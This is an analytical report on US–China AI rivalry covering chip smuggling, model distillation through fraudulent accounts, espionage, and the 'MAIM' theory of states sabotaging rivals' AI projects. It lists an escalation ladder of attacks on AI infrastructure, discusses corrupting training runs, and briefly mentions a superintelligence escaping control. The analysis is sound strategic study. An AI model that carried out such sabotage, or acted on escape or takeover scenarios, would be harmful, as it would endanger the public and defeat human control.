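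Prosecutors allege that a Chinese CEO diverted Nvidia chips on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In a separate Singapore case, the head of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

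Some evidence of smuggling could also be explained by legal renting. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia could have the same traces. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the computing power available to China.

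### Who distilled whose models

A developer can also copy a rival model's abilities by training its own model on the rival's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, and attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba (Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). Better detection may explain part of the increase.

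The same month, three American agencies made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which they called the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

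None of this shows how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 200 million exchanges would yield 400 billion tokens. That is a small amount compared with the many trillions used in a model's first stage of training, but a large amount for the later stage, when developers teach it to reason and use tools. The accusers also compete with the accused companies or work for a government that does.

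DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI in a detailed 2025 account of its R1 model. It said it had trained the underlying model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages happened to contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. The American agencies contradict this, alleging organised campaigns to train both R1 and its underlying model.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. But distilling a competitor's model usually violates the contract governing its use, and Anthropic also bars customers in China. Such a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed it under a false name.

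The case in criminal and property law is less certain. Using false identities or stolen payment details can be fraud. Copyright claims are weak because American law protects only works with a human author. A company that sells answers to the public can hardly call them trade secrets, though it has a better argument that the hidden reasoning behind them is one. Outside the law, developers can appeal only to an expectation of fair dealing, and American developers are badly placed to do so. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

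### Confirmed thefts

Confirmed cases of espionage are far rarer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a company in China. The documents would have helped someone build the machines for training a model but did not include a finished model.

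In 2023 a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems that held the company's models, The New York Times reported in 2024. Model weights have leaked at least twice, apparently without espionage. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared in confidence.

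No foreign government appears to have been publicly caught stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because skilled spies leave few traces and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. But Chinese developers send hundreds of millions of questions to American models, which they would have less need to do if they already had the weights.

### Do the controls defeat themselves?

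Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had shut American companies out of a large market and spurred Chinese competitors to replace them. Nvidia had sales to lose, but others without that interest also argue that controls push the excluded country to smuggle now and to build its own industry, so the leading country eventually loses both its sales there and its control over access to the technology.

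Supporters of the controls instead see the smuggling as evidence that the chips are hard to replace, since nobody would pay middlemen and risk prison for them otherwise. They can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

If the controls are self-defeating, Chinese chips should be quickly replacing American ones and the gap between the two countries' models should be closing. If they are working, Chinese chip output should remain far too small and the gap should hold or widen.

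On chips, the evidence favours supporters of the controls. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so China had a lot to replace. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because controls also restrict the inputs it needs to expand. China's drive for self-reliance also began before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls.

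Yet after Washington began to license the H200, China restricted imports of it, which one would not expect from a government desperate for chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval and Nvidia had stopped shipping more.

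The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter were $2.4 billion, or only $4,000 a chip if they covered all 600,000. That is far below the price of an H200, though Nvidia may have sold some of the chips earlier. If the figure is right, China's government was holding back almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The government therefore caused part of China's shortage in late 2026 itself, to protect domestic chip makers. This supports the critics' point that controls strengthen the case for self-reliance, even if self-reliance is still many years away.

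The gap between models is weaker evidence in favor of the controls. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open model trailed by about three months in early December, and Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Ahmed's figure of nine months is a warning about what could happen rather than a measurement.

China's short lag is surprising if it has so few chips. Suppose an American developer trains with ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and both quadruple their computing power each year. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for older models, the Chinese developer's effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year. It would then match the American model after a little more than eleven months. The measured lags are shorter. Copying could explain the difference, but so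 could a gap in computing power per training run that is smaller than the gap in total chips, or American companies having models they have not released.

The controls probably do slow China down, and evasion undoes part of the slowdown. Smuggling on the scale of the median estimate would have increased China's supply of computing power by about half, which is a lot but far too little to close a 25-to-1 gap in production. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the size of the remaining effect is a matter of judgement. The outcome critics predict would come too late to matter much for a norm meant to last two or three years, but it may matter more than the slowdown for a norm meant to last twenty.

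### Why a copier may want the leader to keep running

A developer that learns from a stronger model needs that model to exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, exp(αA − βB), let A be the copier's level and B the leader's, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 as before. Suppose both advance five steps in a year, with the copier staying a few months behind. The copier's exponent rises by 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. If sabotage stopped the leader for that year, the copier would make only the progress it could make by itself.

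| Steps that depend on copying | Leader keeps running | Leader stops for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 3 of 5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| 4 of 5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

On these numbers, the copier is better off leaving the leader alone once more than two-thirds of its progress comes from copying. The possibility of retaliation would lower that threshold. The Chinese companies may be close to the threshold if the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of their strategy, but not if it is only a supplement.

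China similarly depends on the leader's hardware. An attack that closed TSMC's factories would also cut off chips to smugglers and to data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Chinese developers would suffer for longer than the 25-to-1 production ratio alone suggests, because Huawei cannot expand quickly.

This restraint has limits. The Chinese government decides whether to sabotage a rival, and it may care more about military power than about Alibaba's next model. If it expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would give up a source of training data to prevent that. Copying works only while the leader sells access to its best models. If American companies kept their strongest systems for internal use, as they already do for a while before each release, Chinese developers could not distil those systems just as the American lead was becoming most dangerous to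 China.

Copying has kept a laggard behind before. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union chose to clone IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing its own designs further. The clones worked and were widely used, but they appeared years after the originals, and Soviet computing never caught up. Historians still argue about whether the native designs would have done better. A laggard that relies on copying has reason to tolerate the leader, and the leader has some reason to tolerate a certain amount of copying. Blocking distillation and closing the rental market should widen the American lead, but both would also reduce what China would lose if American AI development stopped.

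## Sabotage and preventive attack on the leader's AI

A laggard that can neither match nor copy a leader's AI may sabotage it. Such sabotage is also a preventive attack if the laggard acts now because it expects to be weaker later. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges fits that description.

### MAIM and the ladder of attacks

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that governments would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter such bids. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being struck first. Under MAIM, the attacker does not wait to be struck. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

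The attacks form a ladder. A government would start by spying on the rival project and secretly interfering with it, then move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A more detailed list comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, who assumes that China is the attacker and the United States the leader:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
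2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics across much of the country

Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply from the top of this list to the bottom. He splits the prediction that MAIM will happen into three premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

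| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. They also imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, and a 17% chance that such attacks happen and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. The inputs are one analyst's judgements. Lowering each by ten points reduces the 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39%.

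### Whether China would expect to lose everything

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. China might expect this if AI systems began to do AI research by themselves, because a small lead could then grow very quickly. A superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than one that remained under it.

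Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, gave three reasons to doubt that the gap would become so large. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal a leading model, and it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lag of a few months could become an overwhelming gap once research is automated. This would follow if progress sped up enough. A follower six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but less than one eight-thousandth of it if capability doubles every two weeks.

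China's leaders would also have to recognise the threat in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. The speed of progress matters too, since a very fast acceleration might be over before China noticed, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the crucial stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond.

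They also expect intelligence agencies to be alert to the danger, since spying on rivals' technology is their job. But political leaders may dismiss a threat that their analysts understand, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. China's recent conduct gives this view some support. It has left licensed American chips waiting in Hong Kong to protect its own chip makers, and a government that expected to lose everything within a few years would hardly do that. But Delaney's 70% is a forecast of what China's leaders will believe as AI advances, and they could change their minds quickly.

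### Whether it would attack

A government that did expect to lose its sovereignty would accept large risks to prevent it, but attacking the United States is very risky. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be even riskier.

Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI develops in small steps, and a leader could keep taking steps that each seem too small to justify war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They also argue that vague threats can deter. For example, no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the US power grid would bring a nuclear response,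 even though the United States has never said exactly where that threshold is.

Their comparison works less well for AI than for the grid. An attack on a power grid is an obvious act of aggression, even if the exact limit is unclear. Companies already use AI for much of their research, and the change to full automation would happen inside private buildings, so a rival would need good spies to know when it had happened. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

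The attacks would also have to work. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier AI as an easy target, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and its chips come through fragile supply chains. Wildeford and Delaney had been less sure that attacks would succeed, since companies can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

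If the leader's computing power quadruples every year and its progress depends on that growth, destroying a fifth of its computers would set it back roughly two months. A delay of roughly six months would require destroying half of them or stopping the supply of new chips. A cyberattack that quietly corrupted training runs could do more harm than its physical damage suggests, because the developer might no longer trust its own models.

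The main weakness in Delaney's 60% estimate is that the attacks China is most likely to try, such as hacking, are the least likely to cause six months of delay. Missile strikes might cause that much delay, but China's missiles that can reach the American mainland were built to carry nuclear warheads, and the United States could mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. His estimate therefore requires attacks that do serious damage without looking like the start of a war. Corrupting training runs is perhaps the best candidate, but nobody outside government knows how well that would work.

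### Whether the leader would back down

Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a race to superintelligence. A settlement would also be easier if China offered to limit its own AI, since the United States would be far less willing to stop its own AI development while its attacker raced ahead. China would probably make that offer if it feared superintelligence enough to attack.

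The RAND researchers questioned whether the threat of sabotage gives a leader any reason to stop, since a government loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. In an illustration with invented numbers, dominance is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage stops its programme 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 20 on average, compared with nothing for stopping voluntarily. The threat therefore deters only if racing brings other losses worth more than 20, such as wasted money or a risk of war.

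Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, arguing that sabotage would be useful even against a leader that could not be deterred. The leader would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it also rejected inspections and negotiations, its rivals would have better evidence that it wanted dominance. This argument makes MAIM more plausible as a way to slow a race but weakens the case that it would keep the peace.

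The United States could also try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of threatening massive retaliation, hardening data centres and hiding how far American AI has advanced. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Pride might also lead the United States to choose deterrence, because politicians could portray any settlement as giving in to blackmail.

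The policies that would make MAIM safer are uncomfortable for a leader. Data centres would be in remote places, so that an attack killed fewer people and was less likely to start a war. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the projects are doing and be able to disrupt them. But a data centre that is open to Chinese intelligence is also easier for criminals to enter, so the leader would have to accept more risk of theft in return for less risk of war.

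### Why Russia may have more reason to attack than China

Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia cannot otherwise compete. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* similarly argues that Vladimir Putin, with little chance of getting the technology first, would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A laggard that expects to catch up quickly has less reason to attack, since the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate it.

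Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value if it were dominated, and the leader has a 50% chance of gaining the power to dominate any state that fails to keep up. An attack would halve that chance, but the expected loss from retaliation is 15 units.

| Laggard | Chance of keeping up | Expected loss without an attack | Loss an attack prevents | Is attacking worth 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | 60% | 20 | 10 | No |
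| Close follower under a strict access norm | 20% | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Distant follower | 5% | 47.5 | 23.75 | Yes |

On these assumptions, an access norm that works too well can lead a state to attack when it would otherwise have competed. A restraint norm that binds the leader has the opposite effect, because it makes domination less likely for everyone. The exact point at which a follower switches from competing to attacking depends on invented numbers, but the direction of each norm's effect does not depend on them.

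The states with the least hope of catching up in AI tend to be the most willing to attack the leader's systems, but only a handful of them have the means. Russia has nuclear weapons and experienced hackers, so it could do real damage and the United States would hesitate before retaliating. Most other states that trail far behind have neither.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, is the most systematic study of when a government might go to war over AI. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper's framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power a government expects, how well different preventive attacks would work, what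 the attacker would lose by them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

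Their variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and would be attacking a weaker rival. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival, probably before anyone could prove how powerful the technology was. If they are right, a laggard that is catching up has more reason than the leader to fear a preventive attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that war is unlikely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could more easily become a war if the Chinese and American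 governments both believed that AI would decide their future.

### Who has attacked nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical comparison, because the attacker usually wants to stop a weapon that does not exist yet. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It finds that attacks were more likely when the two states had previously been in violent conflict, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the target's government was highly autocratic.

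They did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. This seems to support MAIM, since states accepted large risks to stop a threatening technology. But none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States could.

The table sorts the main cases in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* by a rough judgement of overall military strength, to show whether attackers were usually the stronger side. It adds the 2025 attacks on Iran.

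| Attacker's position | Carried out | Considered but not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Israel on Iraq (1981) and Syria (2007); United States on Iraq (1991, 1993 and, with Britain, 1998); Israel and the United States on Iran (2025) | United States on China (early 1960s) and North Korea (1994); Soviet Union on China (1969) and South Africa (1970s); India on Pakistan (1980s) |
| Roughly equal or unclear | Allies on a plant in German-occupied Norway (1942–44); Iran on Iraq (1980); Iraq on Iran (from 1984) | Egypt on Israel (1967) |
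| Weaker | Iraq on Israel (1991) | Libya on Israel (1981); Pakistan on India (1984) |

In past attacks on nuclear facilities, the attacker was usually stronger, and the one clearly weaker attacker failed. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor while the United States and its allies were bombing Iraq, but missed by a long way. Ten years earlier, Libya wanted to attack the same reactor but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help. Fuhrmann observes that weak states will often be unable to destroy an enemy's nuclear programme without allies. Attacks on nuclear scientists follow a similar pattern. According to Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, and the United States and Israel have allegedly done so most often.

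Most of these attackers were also ahead in nuclear technology. Israel and the United States had the bomb and wanted to stop a rival from getting one, so these cases fit Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about preserving a monopoly. The best example of an attacker that believed it was behind is the Allied campaign in Norway. British and American scientists feared that Germany was leading the race to build a bomb, and commandos, aircraft and saboteurs attacked the plant that made heavy water for the German programme. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting one.

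Peacetime attacks are much rarer. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) lists only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The prediction failed, but the sequence fits their finding that violence between states usually comes before such attacks. China and the United States have not fought each other since the Korean War.

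Israel's two earlier targets had each kept the core of their nuclear programme at a single site. Iran had learned to spread its facilities out, and in 1991 American pilots missed some Iraqi sites because they did not know the sites existed. American AI is spread across many data centres, so it resembles Iran's programme more than Iraq's in 1981. The Taiwanese factories that make the chips are more concentrated, but China depends on them too.

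### Sabotage in tournaments

Economists have studied whether people who are losing a contest sabotage more. *Sabotage in Dynamic Tournaments* (2010), by Oliver Gürtler and Johannes Münster, models three players competing over two rounds. In the final round, players direct the most sabotage at a leader who is still within reach. Because everyone foresees this, players who start level don't try to get ahead in the first round. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will similarly discourage states from trying to get ahead in a race to superintelligence.

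Sport offers some evidence because referees record fouls. Christian Deutscher and colleagues (2013) treated fouls in German football as sabotage and found that weaker teams relied on them more. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter (2012) studied judo championships after a rule change removed the penalty for a first minor offence. Sabotage increased, and better-qualified fighters were more often the victims. These findings suggest that the weaker side sabotages more, at least when the penalty is small.

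A larger prize gives leaders, as well as those who trail, a reason to be destructive. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams committed more fouls after Spanish football began to award three points for a win instead of two. Teams that were ahead also brought on more defenders to protect their lead.

In a laboratory experiment by Christine Harbring and colleagues (2007), unequal contestants could damage one another's results in repeated contests. They did so less when the experimenters revealed who was responsible, though victims often retaliated. An untraceable cyberattack is therefore more tempting than a missile with a visible launch site. Footballers risk only a free kick, while governments risk war, so these studies are better evidence of the temptation to sabotage than of how often governments would give in to it. The findings are consistent with Gruetzemacher and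 colleagues' AI strategy games, in which the losing bloc often attacked.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

In March 2026 Iran, a state far behind in AI, damaged an American company's data centres. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at targets across the Gulf. On 1 March, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged infrastructure at a third in Bahrain.

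Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. It groups its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three, and banks, payment companies and other businesses lost service. Amazon warned of a long recovery and urged customers to move their data and software to other regions. At the end of April, it still expected repairs to take several months.

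Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain on 23 March, caused by drone activity. On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry said that an Iranian attack had set fire to the premises of a company it did not name, and the Financial Times reported damage to Amazon's cloud business.

Iran's reasons are less certain than the damage. The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because the site supported enemy military and intelligence work. Iran has not published evidence of this, and it may have described a chance hit as a deliberate one. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the large AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, in response to American threats against Iranian power plants.

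The strikes are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable. Drones that probably cost tens of thousands of dollars each disabled buildings full of far more expensive equipment, in a country with modern air defences. The strikes also hit several sites at once, which defeated a backup system designed for an accident at a single site. But these buildings were a short flight from Iran, while most American AI training takes place thousands of kilometres from any likely attacker. The evidence therefore applies mainly to data centres that American companies put in the Gulf.

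The strikes are weak evidence that laggards will attack because of AI norms. Iran was already at war and retaliated against airports, ports and energy sites as well as data centres. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model there. Iran did not demand that the United States slow its AI development. Even the threat against the Abu Dhabi campus was about power plants, and Iran would presumably have chosen another valuable American asset if the campus had not existed. The episode resembles Iraq's missile attacks in 1991 more than it resembles MAIM. Still, governments that fear American AI will have noticed how much damage a few drones could do.

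### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

A leader could reduce the danger by convincing laggards that it would not use its AI to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this idea, arguing that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peace would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest (2026) examine the problem more closely in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could credibly commit not to attack another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI made it easy.

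One way is to send costly signals, actions that a government with aggressive plans would lose too much by imitating. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage their own country's reputation. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that superintelligence would make much worse. One is the power-shift problem, an extreme form of the commitment problem: a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once that country is far stronger. If the United States would lose 5 by breaking a promise not to trample its rivals and gain 50 by trampling them, even an aggressive government would happily make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but that hardly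 matters to a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A sincere president may leave office or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. However honest the present administration is, if each new one has a 20% chance of being willing to override its rivals' interests, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the next three will be.

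Foreclosure guarantees are meant to avoid both problems by making trampling very difficult or impossible, so that intentions matter less. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that an AI system learns to follow. Delaney mentions a stronger version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Patell and Guest also discuss hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and limits on who in government may use them.

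The guarantee would be hard to prove. China would need to know that the model it inspected was the one the Pentagon used, that no unrestricted copy existed, and that the training had worked, which even developers cannot yet verify. An inspection thorough enough to satisfy China might also give it the chance to steal the model. The United States would also have to give up a military option that some of its officials want to keep.

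Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. A rival may doubt that superintelligence would bring decisive power, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If China puts these at 50%, 60% and 50%, it sees a 15% chance of being trampled. If U.S. restraint lowers the last figure to 20%, that chance falls to 6%. If China would attack only when the chance was above 10%, this reduction would prevent an attack even though China still distrusted the United States. The guarantees might also need to last only until China caught up or found other protection.

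Private companies build the models, and rivals may not distinguish them from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore do little to reassure Beijing unless it also bound the American government.

A leader can also prepare for reassurance to fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience makes an attack less useful to a laggard, but it also removes a means of stopping the leader.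 A laggard that is about to lose that means and still fears domination would have more reason to attack before the leader finishes its defences, so reassurance should come before resilience.
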